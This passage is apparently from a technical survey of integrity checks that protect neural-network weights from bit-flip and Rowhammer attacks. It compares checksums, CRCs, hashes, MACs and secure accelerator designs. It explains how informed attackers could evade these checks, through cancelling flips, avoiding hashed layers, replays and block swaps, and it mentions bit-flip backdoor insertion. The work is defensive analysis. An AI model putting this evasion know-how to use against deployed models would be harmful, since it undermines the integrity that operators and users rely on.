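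On this assumption, if an attacker flips the second-highest bit in 30 separate groups, about half the flips will go undetected and stay in place, but the chance that all 30 go undetected is about one in a billion. This holds only while the key and the distance stay secret. Someone who knows both can calculate *M* for every group and make only flips that keep it within a band.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the argument in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) that its backdoor attack, which flips at most one bit per memory page, could bypass RADAR by avoiding sign bits. The paper does not test this. One version of the attack, on the image classifier ResNet-32, used 95 flips. Even if each flip changed a weight by only 8, the chance of no alarm would be about 0.2%, and it is unclear whether such small changes could still insert the backdoor.

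The paper also estimates that protecting every bit position would add 40% to ResNet-20's running time, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of positions. That estimate is probably too high, because the sum already includes all eight bits of each weight and a longer signature mainly takes more storage.

Real Rowhammer attacks can flip bits in any position, as Roy and colleagues' backdoors did with 70 to 434 flips per network. If the positions are random, RADAR would detect a single flip in a group only about a quarter of the time. With at least 70 flips, it would still almost certainly raise an alarm, but its repair would leave most of the altered weights in the network.

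A bigger gap is that RADAR adds up only the 8-bit weights. It would miss all the flips in Abumandour and colleagues' attack, which targets the biases and other high-precision numbers. Adding those numbers to the sums would not be enough, because a signature covers only two or three bits of each number, and a 32-bit number has many more bits that can do damage when flipped.

### Later work

Later papers have proposed replacements for RADAR more often than they have tested it. Javaheripi and Koushanfar's *HASHTAG* (2021) replaces the sums with a short hash of each selected layer. It reports a detection rate of 100%, compared with 97.5% for RADAR on ResNet-20 and 96.2% on ResNet-18. The RADAR figures come from Li and colleagues' paper, not from a new test, and measure the share of individual bit flips detected. *HASHTAG* mainly measures the share of attacked networks that set off an alarm, and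 RADAR's rate would be higher by that measure.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) consider checking every weight too slow, so *NeuroPots* applies the additive checksum to only a few weights, which serve as decoys. The method multiplies a few of the values that pass between layers by a factor such as 2, and divides the weights applied to them by the same factor. The network's output hardly changes, but with a factor of 2, a bit flip in one of those weights does twice the damage, so an attacker's gradient-based search tends to choose those weights.

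The device then adds up only the decoy weights, about 0.5% of the total in the image classifier ResNet-34, and compares the full sum for each small block with a stored value. In tests with one flip per 4 KB memory page, about 72% of the flips hit decoys and the check detected every attack. Storing the full sum exposes flips in lower bits that RADAR can miss, though two opposite flips in the same block would still cancel. Random faults can hit any weight, so most of them would fall outside the check. Liu and colleagues compared their method with two other detection schemes but not with RADAR.

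Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, list RADAR among the run-time integrity checks, together with *HASHTAG*, *NeuroPots* and LIMA, which embeds marks in the weights to protect their top bits. Their own defence inserts dummy neurons and layers instead of running a check. These do not affect the result but shift the weights in memory, so an attacker no longer knows where the damaging bits are. They did not test RADAR, so the detection rates quoted for it still come from Li and colleagues' own experiments on two image classifiers.

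## Do CRCs and hashes catch more, and can some layers be skipped?

CRCs and hashes catch more kinds of change than RADAR's two-bit checksum because they depend on every bit of every weight and on the order of the weights. But they can only detect changes in the layers they check, and HASHTAG, a hash-based method from 2021, checks only a few. Checking those few is enough to detect the standard bit-flip attack, but probably not an attack that avoids them.

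### How a CRC works

A CRC treats the stored bits as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed shorter number and keeps the remainder. The division uses XOR instead of subtraction. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, so nothing carries over from one position to the next. The divisor is called the generator polynomial, because each 1 in it stands for a power of *x*. For example, 1011 stands for *x*<sup>3</sup> + *x* + 1.

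This divisor leaves a three-bit remainder, so the device first appends three zeros to the data. The weight 5 becomes 00000101000. The device lines up the divisor with the first 1 and applies XOR, which turns 101000 into 000100. The remaining bits, 100, are shorter than the divisor, so they are the CRC.

| Change to the weight 5 | Stored bits | CRC | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00000101 | 100 | – |
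| Sign bit: 5 becomes −123 | 10000101 | 111 | Yes |
| Sign bit and lowest bit: 5 becomes −124 | 10000100 | 100 | No |

Each flip changes the remainder by a pattern that depends only on its position. With this divisor, the patterns repeat every seven positions. The sign bit and the lowest bit are seven positions apart, so their patterns are the same and cancel.

### What the distance guarantees

The Hamming distance of a CRC is the smallest number of flips that can go undetected, so a CRC with a distance of 3 always detects any one or two flips. With a well-chosen divisor, an *r*-bit CRC keeps this distance as long as the data and the CRC together have at most 2<sup>*r*</sup> − 1 bits. For the three-bit CRC above, the limit is seven bits, which is too few for even one weight.

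The same rule gives the sizes that Li and colleagues quote for a distance of 3: 7 bits for a group of 8 weights and 13 bits for a group of 512. A 13-bit CRC detects every pair of flips in its group, including the opposite sign-bit flips that an additive checksum misses. It also detects any change confined to 13 neighbouring bits, and so any change to a single weight. But it misses about one case in 8,192 when many bits change at random, and it needs 6.5 times as much storage as RADAR's two bits.

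The FAA report by Koopman, Driscoll and Hall found that CRCs are generally better than checksums in a wide variety of uses, and that the distance matters most in many practical situations. A distance applies only up to a certain length of data, so *Fast CRCs* (2010) includes the maximum length in a CRC's guaranteed performance, along with the distance and the ability to detect bursts of neighbouring errors. Higher distances are practical too. Senger (2020), in *CRC error detection for CAN XL*, describes a distance of 6 for every message length in a new version of the CAN network protocol, which carries up to 2,048 bytes of data per message. On a block of 2,048 weights, that distance would guarantee detection of any five flips.

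A device can also compute one CRC for its whole model. A 32-bit CRC with a suitable divisor keeps a Hamming distance of 3 for models up to about 537 MB, far more than a microcontroller can store. This single CRC would show that the model had changed, but not in which layer.

### Why a CRC does not stop an informed attacker

These guarantees suit random errors, but an attacker can choose flips that cancel. Suppose *A* is the approved data and *D* marks the flipped positions with ones, so the altered data is *A* XOR *D*. For a CRC that starts from zero, as in the example,

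CRC(*A* XOR *D*) = CRC(*A*) XOR CRC(*D*).

This property is called linearity. The attack goes undetected exactly when CRC(*D*) is zero, whatever the weights are. An attacker who knows the divisor and the layout of the data can therefore find undetectable patterns without knowing the weights or the reference value. Starting the CRC from a secret number does not help, because that number affects both results equally and cancels out.

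Hiding a flip from a CRC takes little extra work. In a group of 512 weights with a 13-bit CRC, the attacker needs at least two more flips to cancel the change that one damaging flip makes to the CRC. By a rough count, about a thousand pairs of bits in the group would do this, many of them made up of low-order bits that hardly affect the network. But with Rowhammer, each extra flip needs a weak memory cell in the right place.

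### The Pearson hash in HASHTAG

Javaheripi and Koushanfar's *HASHTAG* uses the Pearson hash, which replaces the division with table lookups. The table *T* contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order, each exactly once. The device reads the weights *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on as bytes, and updates the hash after each one:

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *T*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

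The last value is the layer's 8-bit hash. As a smaller example with two-bit numbers, let *T* turn 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and let the hash start at 0.

| Inputs | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>3</sub> (final hash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (approved) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 (one change) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 3 (two changes that cancel) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single changed weight always changes the final hash, no matter how many of its bits changed. If only *x*<sub>*m*</sub> changes, the previous hash, *h*<sub>*m*−1</sub>, stays the same, so XORing it with the new *x*<sub>*m*</sub> gives a different number. *T* never turns two different numbers into the same one, so *h*<sub>*m*</sub> changes too. At the next step, XORing the old and new hashes with the same weight gives two different numbers, and *T* keeps them different. The same holds at every later step, so the final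 hashes differ.

A second change, at *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, can undo the first. Write *h*′<sub>*n*−1</sub> for the altered hash just before it and *x*′<sub>*n*</sub> for the new weight. Because *T* is one-to-one, the hash returns to its approved value only if

*h*′<sub>*n*−1</sub> XOR *x*′<sub>*n*</sub> = *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Everything here except *x*′<sub>*n*</sub> is already fixed, so exactly one of its 256 possible values restores the hash. If the second change is effectively random, the chance of a miss is about 1 in 256, or 0.4%. In the two-bit example, only one of the four values, 3, restores the hash. The same reasoning applies to opposite sign-bit flips, because whether they cancel depends on how the random table scrambled the first change.

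Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested this by changing between 2 and 16 values in a stream of 1,000. In every case the miss rate settled at about 0.4%. Devices that need a lower rate can use a longer hash, which *HASHTAG* suggests making by repeating the process and joining the results. With two independent tables, the miss rate would fall to about 1 in 65,536.

### The printed bound

The check in *HASHTAG* misses an attack with probability (1/256)<sup>*l*</sup>, where *l* is the number of attacked layers with more than one changed weight, so it detects the attack with probability 1 − (1/256)<sup>*l*</sup>. With two such layers, it would miss about 1 attack in 65,536. The paper gives (1/256)<sup>*l*</sup> as a lower bound on detection, but read literally, that would mean detection becomes less likely as the attacker alters more layers.

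Even the corrected bound applies only if the device hashes every attacked layer. An unhashed layer adds no factor of 1/256, so if the attacker changes only unhashed layers, the check is certain to miss the attack.

The bound also assumes that the attacker cannot calculate the hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar allow the attacker to know the hash's table but keep secret the order in which the device reads each layer's weights. In their example, a convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, and the device reads along one dimension first. Four dimensions can be ordered in only 24 ways, so if the device uses one of these orders, an attacker has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing it. An attacker who guesses correctly can choose flips that keep the hash unchanged. A random order of all the weights would be much harder to guess. A cryptographic tag relies instead on a secret key that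 is too long to guess.

### How HASHTAG chooses layers

To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers it ranks as most sensitive. The ranking is based on an estimate of how much the network's error would change if a weight *w* changed sign. The sign change shifts the weight by 2*w* in size, and multiplying this by the weight's gradient *g* gives an estimated effect of 2*wg*. Squaring this and dropping the constant factor gives the weight's score, (*w* × *g*)<sup>2</sup>.

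A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores. Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose five because the attack usually hit no layer more than about five times. Calculating the gradients takes a single backward pass through the network, as in training, on 20 training images per class.

However, the score is based on a weight change of 2*w*, while a sign-bit flip always changes an 8-bit weight by 128. With equal gradients, a weight of 60 scores 900 times as high as a weight of 2, and a weight of zero scores zero. Yet Li and colleagues found that the attack mostly flips bits in small weights. Multiplying the gradient by 128 and the layer's scale factor would give a closer estimate.

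On ResNet-20, the two highest-ranked layers still received the most flips. Javaheripi and Koushanfar then attacked each of six networks 50 times, stopping each attack once accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

| Network | Layers | Average flips per attack | Hashed layers needed to detect all 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
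| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 |

MobileNetV2 needed the most hashed layers, probably because an attack on it takes only three flips on average, which can touch at most three of its 53 layers. With three hashed layers, the check detected about 96% of the attacks. VGG11, which took 90 flips to attack, needed only one.

The perfect scores are less certain than they look, because a check that missed 5% of attacks would still have about an 8% chance of detecting 50 in a row. The layer counts in the table are also the smallest that worked against these same attacks, so a new set of attacks might require checking more layers.

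Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to hash seven layers of ResNet-18 and eight of ResNet-20 to find every flip. With only two layers hashed, an alarm shows that the network has changed, but some of the flips may be in other layers, so HASHTAG reloads the whole model.

### Changes in the unhashed layers

On MobileNetV2, 48 of the 53 layers are not hashed, so the hashes cannot detect changes in them. The detection rates therefore depend on the attacker changing at least one of the other five. The attack in the experiments usually does, because it also uses gradients to look for the most sensitive weights.

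An informed attacker can avoid the hashed layers. The ranking formula is published, so anyone with the weights and some data can calculate which layers it selects. *HASHTAG* describes its evaluation as one where the attacker knows these layers, but the experiments use the standard attack, which does not use that knowledge. A fair test would exclude the hashed layers from the attacker's search.

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker would have alternatives, though they did not run that test on HASHTAG. They attacked ResNet-20 three times with different batches of data, using 20 flips each time. Each attack concentrated on a few layers and reduced accuracy to random guessing, but no layer received a flip in all three. They conclude that checking a few layers chosen in advance can easily miss attacks, and that it fails against an attacker who looks for alternatives. This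 doesn't contradict HASHTAG's result on the same type of network, because hashing two layers can still catch three attacks that have no layer in common.

Avoiding the sensitive parts of a network can increase the number of bit flips an attack needs. Liu and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 with an extended version of their decoy method, NeuroPots. They treated two highly sensitive layers entirely as decoys, added decoys in three others and made some of the remaining neurons less sensitive. An attacker who knew this and avoided the decoys needed between 82 and 243 flips, compared with 14 on the original network. HASHTAG does not make the unhashed layers less sensitive, so avoiding its hashed layers would probably require fewer additional flips. Even 82 flips is within the range of the Rowhammer backdoors described earlier.

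*Aegis* (2023) discusses two targeted attacks, TBT and TA-LBF, that flip bits in a network's final layer. HASHTAG would detect them only if its ranking selected that layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar write that their method also applies to targeted attacks, but they tested only attacks on overall accuracy. A developer could reduce the risk of missing final-layer attacks by always hashing that layer.

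Random faults do not follow the ranking, so the chance of detecting a single random flip equals the share of stored bits that the hashes cover, which can be small. Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack on biases and other high-precision numbers does not need the layers HASHTAG protects, though they did not test HASHTAG.

To skip a layer safely, developers would have to show that no realistic change within it can do harm. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) defines such changes precisely by limiting how many weights or biases an attacker alters and how many bits flip in each. Testing every case soon becomes impossible. One of the larger layers of ResNet-20 has 36,864 weights, or 294,912 bits, which gives about 43 billion possible pairs of flips and about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> sets of three. Skipping the layer would therefore require a mathematical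 proof, and a new one whenever retraining changed the weights.

### Weight-encoding detection

An earlier method, described in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020), also checks only part of the network. It encodes the sensitive weights and relies on an attack's bit flips being close together. According to the later NeuroPots paper, the method trains a very small network to turn weights from a few of the most sensitive layers into a secret code. The device recomputes this code and compares it with the stored one.

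*HASHTAG* compares its method with weight encoding, using figures from the 2020 paper. Weight encoding detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20, with 12% false alarms. On ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 it detected every attack, with 4% and 6% false alarms. HASHTAG raised no false alarms on any of the three models. The same weights always give the same hash, so a mismatch means that the weights, the reference value or the calculation has changed.

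The false-alarm figures may not measure the same thing, though. Weight encoding is designed to distinguish attacks from random flips that don't affect accuracy. If its false alarms include networks with these harmless flips, HASHTAG would also flag those networks whenever a flip fell in a hashed layer. An integrity check should flag them, because the weights are no longer the approved ones.

Both methods depend on the attacker choosing sensitive weights. Liu and Wen helped develop weight encoding and later NeuroPots. The NeuroPots paper cites weight encoding when it calls checks on layers chosen in advance potentially "suboptimal". In that paper's tests, NeuroPots detected more attacks than weight encoding did.

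### Attackers who adapt

Liu and colleagues tested NeuroPots against four attackers who knew how it worked but not where the decoys were. One avoided the 2% of weights with the largest gradients. Another ran the attack search 50 times in advance and then avoided the neurons it hit most often, since these were likely to be decoys. The check detected all the attacks on six networks. But an attacker who knows where every decoy is can avoid them all and go undetected. NeuroPots places its decoys partly at random, which makes them harder to find than the layers HASHTAG checks, which anyone can calculate.

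A purely random choice of what to check is also hard to predict, but it requires checking much more. On ResNet-20, Liu and colleagues had to monitor at least half of the neurons to detect more than 90% of standard attacks.

Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) criticise NeuroPots in *Crossfire* for missing changes outside its decoys. They tested both NeuroPots and RADAR on graph neural networks, which process data about connected items such as the atoms in a molecule. Their own method combines decoys with hashes of layers, rows and columns. The layer hashes detect a change, and the row and column hashes then locate it, even if the attacker has avoided every decoy.

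Skipping layers saves little storage. HASHTAG needs one byte per hashed layer plus a 256-byte table that several layers can share. Hashing all 20 layers of ResNet-20 with a shared table would take 276 bytes, so the main drawback of full coverage is the time needed to read every weight.

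## When is a cryptographic check needed?

A device needs a cryptographic check when an attacker can choose what to write into the memory that holds the weights. A CRC is enough to detect random faults, but detecting changes by an attacker who knows how the check works requires either a cryptographic hash stored out of the attacker's reach or a MAC. MAC tags can stay in the same unprotected memory as the weights, and only the key needs protection.

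### What the secret key adds

An attacker who can write anywhere in main memory can change the weights and replace an unkeyed reference value to match. If the reference value is a MAC tag, an attacker without the key has to guess it. An 8-byte tag has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, and guesses can only be tested on the device. At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take more than half a million years.

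Small models may not need a key. The standard cryptographic hash SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, so the reference values for the 20 layers of ResNet-20 would take 640 bytes of protected memory. The hash has to be this long because, without a secret key, an attacker can use a separate computer to search for other data with the same hash, with no time limit.

Encryption does not replace a MAC. Secure accelerators usually encrypt memory in counter mode, which XORs the data with a pad, a string of bits computed from a secret key. For example, the pad 11010010 turns the weight 5 (00000101) into 11010111. An attacker who knows neither the weight nor the key can still flip the top bit of the stored value, which is the sign bit, and the device then decrypts the result to 10000101, or −123.

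Some products nevertheless offer only encryption. Shrivastava and Sarangi's *Securator* (2023) describes how Intel made this choice for SGX, which isolates sensitive programs and their memory. The earlier version checked integrity but could protect only 256 MB. To protect up to 512 GB in the newer server version, Intel gave up the hardware's integrity and replay protection.

### Block swapping and replay

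Devices usually divide a layer into blocks and give each block its own tag. If the tag depends only on the key and the data, a genuine block passes the check wherever it is in memory, so an attacker can swap two blocks and their tags undetected. For example, if each block holds one row of a classifier's last layer, swapping the rows for "cat" and "dog" makes the network label most cats as dogs and vice versa. Including the block's address when computing the tag prevents this.

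An attacker can also record a block with its tag and write both back later, which is called a replay. The address is still correct and the tag is genuine, but the data is out of date. A replay could undo an update that corrected faulty weights. It could also restore activations, the values that pass between layers, from an earlier camera picture. To stop this, the device includes a version number that changes with every write to that address. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, give the usual form:

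tag = MAC<sub>key</sub>(data, address, version)

When the device reads a block, it recomputes the tag from the address it is reading and the expected version. A swapped block has the wrong address and a replayed block has the wrong version, so neither block's stored tag matches the recomputed one.

### Integrity trees and fixed weights

Version numbers work only if the attacker can't change the number the device checks against. An ordinary processor writes to memory in an unpredictable order, so each block needs its own number. In SGX, the number takes 56 bits for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage. The numbers usually take up too much space to keep on the chip. But if they are in main memory, an attacker can restore an old block, its tag and its version number together.

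Secure processors prevent replay of old data with an integrity tree, also called a Merkle tree. In a tree with eight branches, the processor computes a tag for each group of eight version numbers, then a tag for each group of eight tags, and so on until one value, the root, is left and stored on the chip. One megabyte of data has 16,384 version numbers, which reduce to 2,048 tags, then 256, 32, 4 and finally 1. To replay a block, an attacker would have to restore old values all the way up to the root, which the attacker can't change. However, reading one block can require extra reads at every level.

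A neural network accelerator doesn't need the tree, because it follows a fixed schedule and can work out the version numbers itself. The weights don't change while the network runs, so in *MgX* they all share one version number, which goes up when the device loads a new model. The device overwrites activations for every input, so their version number combines a count of the inputs with the layer number. Two counters on the chip are enough for both. The device also chooses new keys when it initialises, so blocks recorded before then no longer pass the check.

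Hua and colleagues simulated this scheme on an open-source accelerator design from the chip maker Xilinx. The scheme slowed the network by less than 1%, while general-purpose tree-based protection slowed it by 20–30%.

The same group's *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete accelerator whose security doesn't depend on the computer controlling it. They built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed. It encrypted data but didn't check integrity, and it ran at most 3.1% slower than the original. They tested the integrity check in simulation, where encryption and checking together added 2.4% to memory traffic, compared with 35.3% for a design based on Intel's.

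### How much data should one tag cover?

Without the tree and the stored version numbers, the tags are the main remaining memory overhead. An 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block adds 8/64, or 12.5%, to storage. It adds the same percentage to memory traffic, because the accelerator has to fetch each tag along with its block. The table shows the effect of larger blocks on a ResNet-20 layer with 36,864 one-byte weights.

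| Data covered by one tag | Number of tags | Total size of the tags | Added storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 576 | 4,608 bytes | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 72 | 576 bytes | 1.6% |
| 4,096 bytes | 9 | 72 bytes | 0.2% |
| The whole layer | 1 | 8 bytes | 0.02% |

The device can't verify any part of a block until it has read the whole block. With one tag per layer, it must either store 36,864 weights before using the first one or start computing with unverified weights. A failed check also locates the change less precisely.

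*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of the MGX scheme. On a server accelerator, MGX slowed the network by 10.9% with 64-byte blocks and by 4.3% with 512-byte blocks. Both figures are well above the 1% limit that Hua and colleagues reported for their own design.

Results for GuardNN differ even more. In simulations by Shrivastava and Sarangi, GuardNN reduced performance by 64% or 75% (their paper gives both figures). They used 64-byte blocks, whereas GuardNN's designers matched the block size to the 512 bytes their accelerator writes at a time. These simulations are useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions, but they don't reliably predict the slowdown of a real device.

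### Combining block tags into a layer tag

Securator computes a tag for every block and XORs the tags into one layer tag instead of storing each one. The order of the XORs doesn't affect the result, so the accelerator can read the blocks in whatever order suits the calculation. It needs only a register, a small on-chip store, to hold the running result.

This is safe only if each block tag depends on the block's position. The table uses four-bit tags to show why.

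| | First tag | Second tag | Third tag | Layer tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved layer | 0110 | 1011 | 0001 | 1100 |
| First two blocks swapped, position left out | 1011 | 0110 | 0001 | 1100 |
| First two blocks swapped, position included | 0101 | 1110 | 0001 | 1010 |

Without the position, swapping blocks only reorders their tags, so the layer tag stays the same. Identical blocks also have equal tags, which cancel. An attacker could therefore replace two identical blocks, such as two blocks of zeros, with two copies of any other block, without knowing the key.

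Xuan and colleagues call the swap a re-permutation attack and present it as a danger of combining tags by XOR. The attack doesn't work against Securator because its tags include the layer, the version and the block's index. *Seculator* (2022), a preprint of the same design, also states that each tag contains the block's position.

If each block's tag also covers the block's position, an attacker who changes several blocks can avoid detection only if the changes in their tags cancel. This weakness exists with both CRCs and MACs, but an attacker can calculate which changes cancel in a CRC without a key, while doing so for a MAC requires the key.

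### Securator's layer tags

For activations, Securator keeps one running tag for everything it writes and others for what it reads back. If the data is unchanged, the written and read tags match once the next layer has read everything. No earlier layer writes the weights, so the device needs an approved layer tag to compare them with.

A small circuit generates the version numbers, which follow a simple pattern. For example, if three parts of an output each receive contributions from two inputs, the accelerator writes them with versions 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Three parameters per layer describe all such patterns.

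If an attacker altered a block and the accelerator read it twice, XORing both tags into the result, the two equal tags would cancel and the change would go unnoticed. Securator therefore tracks the first read of each activation block separately. Its published rules still seem to leave one gap. If the accelerator reads a block three times and the attacker makes the same change to only the second and third reads, their tags cancel and the check passes.

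Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated a small accelerator and found that Securator was 20.56% faster than the closest competing design, *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022). TNPU also has no tree for its data, but it uses a tag for every block. Shrivastava and Sarangi also added Securator's circuits to an accelerator on an FPGA to show that the parts fit together, but this prototype could not raise an alarm when a check failed.

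### Block, layer and model tags

SeDA (2025) combines block tags into layer tags and can cover all the weights with a single model tag. Layer and model tags are small enough to keep on the chip, which removes the extra memory traffic. However, the model tag gives no result until the network has finished its calculation.

Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks running on a Google server chip and a Samsung phone chip. With layer tags in main memory, SeDA added 0.12% to memory traffic on the server chip and 0.03% on the phone chip. The slowdown was less than 1%.

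Two follow-up papers from 2026 address a problem that mainly affects activations. One layer may write its results in pieces of a different size from those the next layer reads. If the tagged blocks match only the first layout, the accelerator has to read and verify extra data. In *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) choose a block size that evenly divides both the overlapping and the remaining parts. For example, if pieces of length 6 and 4 overlap by 2, the remaining parts are 4 and 2 long, so blocks of length 2 fit everywhere. In simulation, protection added less than 1.6% to memory-access energy, compared with about 30% for an SGX-style design with 64-byte blocks.

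Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, place a block boundary wherever either layer has one. In their worked example, this reduces the data read for one piece from 48 values to 20, still using two tags. In simulations with three image networks, their system, Seculor, improved performance by 50.2% on average over earlier secure designs. The gain would probably be smaller for fixed weights, since developers can arrange them in advance to suit the layer that reads them.

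Seculor starts computing before it has verified the layer. If the layer tag doesn't match at the end, the accelerator stops and discards the results. This is safe only if nothing outside the chip has acted on those results, so the accelerator must hold back the final output in particular until the check passes.

### SILK's streaming check

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) checks the data as it arrives, so the accelerator doesn't have to wait for a whole layer. It is designed for language models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. It divides 4-bit weights into 256-byte units and hides a 36-bit check for each unit in the lowest bits of the weights, a technique covered in the next section.

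The checks form a chain. SILK updates a secret internal state with each unit and uses it to compute the next check, so a change to one unit also makes the later checks unpredictable. After 32 units, or 8 KB, a 16-byte tag covers the whole segment. The weights and results then pass through three stages:

1. A unit that passes its own check waits in a buffer.
2. Once the next unit has passed too, the accelerator may compute with the first one. A stricter setting waits for two or four more units.
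3. The results leave the chip only after the tags of all the segments they depend on have passed.

SILK locks a key after 64 failed checks, which limits how many times an attacker can guess. With the basic setting, an altered unit then has about a one in a billion chance of entering the calculation. The chance that a result based on altered weights leaves the chip is about 1 in 2<sup>122</sup>.

Qi and colleagues simulated the circuit while it read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. SILK added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a design that stores a separate 4-byte tag for every 256 bytes. In their tests, no altered data led to any output.

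SILK's designers have not built a chip. They estimate that in a 7-nanometre process, the checking circuit and its memory would take up 25% as much area as the accelerator, which is a lot for a small device. SILK also depends on reading data in order. Fetching 512 bytes of weights from a random location requires transferring 8.7 times as much data.

### A check on a real chip

Maji, Lee and colleagues built and tested a chip that recognises thumbprints for a smart card and reads its weights from external memory (*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, 2023). The developers set the lowest bit of each weight to give it an even number of ones, then encrypt the weights in blocks of 64. The chip decrypts each block and checks that every weight still has an even number of ones.

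Unlike counter mode, this encryption scrambles the whole block if an attacker changes any bit of it. Each of the 64 weights then has a 50% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>. The check therefore works much like a MAC but needs no separate tag. The encryption also depends on the memory address, which prevents an attacker from swapping blocks. But it doesn't include a version number, so an old block would still pass at its original address if the key stayed the same.

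The chip detected all 100,000 faults that Maji and colleagues introduced into the model. A test of this size makes a miss rate above about 0.003% unlikely, but it can't confirm one as low as 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>. The protection, which includes a sensor for faults during the calculation, added 5.9% to the chip's area and 37% to the energy of each multiply-and-add. The energy increase is much larger than the simulated slowdowns above, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

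### ModelShield: a check in software

All these designs need special hardware. *ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead runs its check as software on an ordinary graphics card. After each calculation, the card hashes every layer and compares the hashes with stored ones before returning the answer. If a layer has changed, the program can reload the correct weights.

ModelShield stores its hashes without a key, in the same memory as the weights. Guo and colleagues accept this because they assume the attacker can only use Rowhammer. To hide a change to the weights, the attacker would have to change the stored hash to match, which normally requires flipping some bits from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. According to earlier research they cite, the cells in one memory row flip in only one direction. They put the attacker's chance of success at 1 in 2<sup>127</sup> for SHA-256.

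This argument is weaker for the recommended version, which uses xxHash, a faster, non-cryptographic hash of only 64 bits. By the same reasoning, the chance of a reachable hash is about 1 in 2 billion. An attacker who knows the weights could use another computer to try billions of variations of an attack until one gives a reachable hash. The attack would still need weak memory cells in all the right places, so it would be difficult but possible. An attacker whose software can write to the memory directly could replace both the weights and the hashes.

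Guo and colleagues chose xxHash for speed. On an NVIDIA 1080 Ti card, checking three image networks with SHA-256 increased the running time by 168% to 781%. Most hashes process data sequentially, which makes poor use of the card's ability to do many calculations at once. ModelShield therefore splits a layer of *n* pieces into √*n* chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the results. For 10,000 pieces, this takes 198 sequential steps instead of 9,999.

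With xxHash and parallel chunks, the check added 0.12% for ResNet-20 and 1.76% for the larger VGG-11. For MobileNetV2, the paper reports 0.10%, but its timings imply about 1%. Guo and colleagues report no results for SHA-256 with parallel chunks. If parallel chunks sped up SHA-256 by the same factor as xxHash, the check would add roughly 4% to 13%. That overhead might well be acceptable on a server in return for a cryptographic hash, whose reference values the server could then keep in protected memory.

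### Signed model files

Run-time checks rely on the device having loaded the right model. Developers can ensure this with a digital signature. They compute a hash of the model file and sign it with a private key that never leaves their organisation. The device verifies the signature with the matching public key before it loads the file. The camera in the first section, which accepts new weights from a memory card, could then accept legitimate updates and reject files from anyone else.

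A signature suits this purpose better than a MAC because the device holds no secret that can sign a file. If many devices shared a MAC key, an attacker who extracted it from one of them could forge models for all the others. With a signature, the device only has to protect the public key from replacement.

A valid signature doesn't show that a file is current. An attacker could replay a whole file by installing an older signed model with a known fault. To prevent this, the developers include a version number in the signed data, and the device rejects any model with a number lower than the highest it has accepted. The device must store that highest number in memory that an attacker can't reset.

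The signature also doesn't protect the weights after loading, as Qi and colleagues point out for load-time checks in general. To check them after loading as well, the device can verify the signature once, compute a hash or tag for each layer from the verified data, and use these as reference values while it runs. It must compute them from the same bytes whose signature it verified, not from a second read of the file, because the file could change between reads.

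GuardNN lets users who run a model on someone else's hardware verify which weights produced an answer, without trusting the computer that controls the accelerator. The accelerator hashes the weights when it loads them and records the instructions it carries out. It then signs the hashes of the weights, instructions, input and output with a private key built into the chip. On the prototype, signing took 4.8 milliseconds per output.

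## Can the check bits be stored inside the weights?

Yes, developers can overwrite many of a weight's lowest bits with check bits for the higher ones, because the lowest bits matter so little. This avoids the extra storage that ordinary ECC needs, which is 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, or 12.5%, according to *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026). But the check bits are then in the same memory as the weights, outside the trust boundary.

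### Parity in spare bits

A parity bit makes the number of ones in a group of bits even. The weight 5 (00000101) already has two ones. The weight −3 (11111101) has seven, so the developers change its lowest bit and store −4 (11111100). If any one bit of either weight flips later, the number of ones becomes odd. If two bits flip in the same weight, the number stays even and the check misses the change. The thumbprint chip in the previous section combines this rule with encryption.

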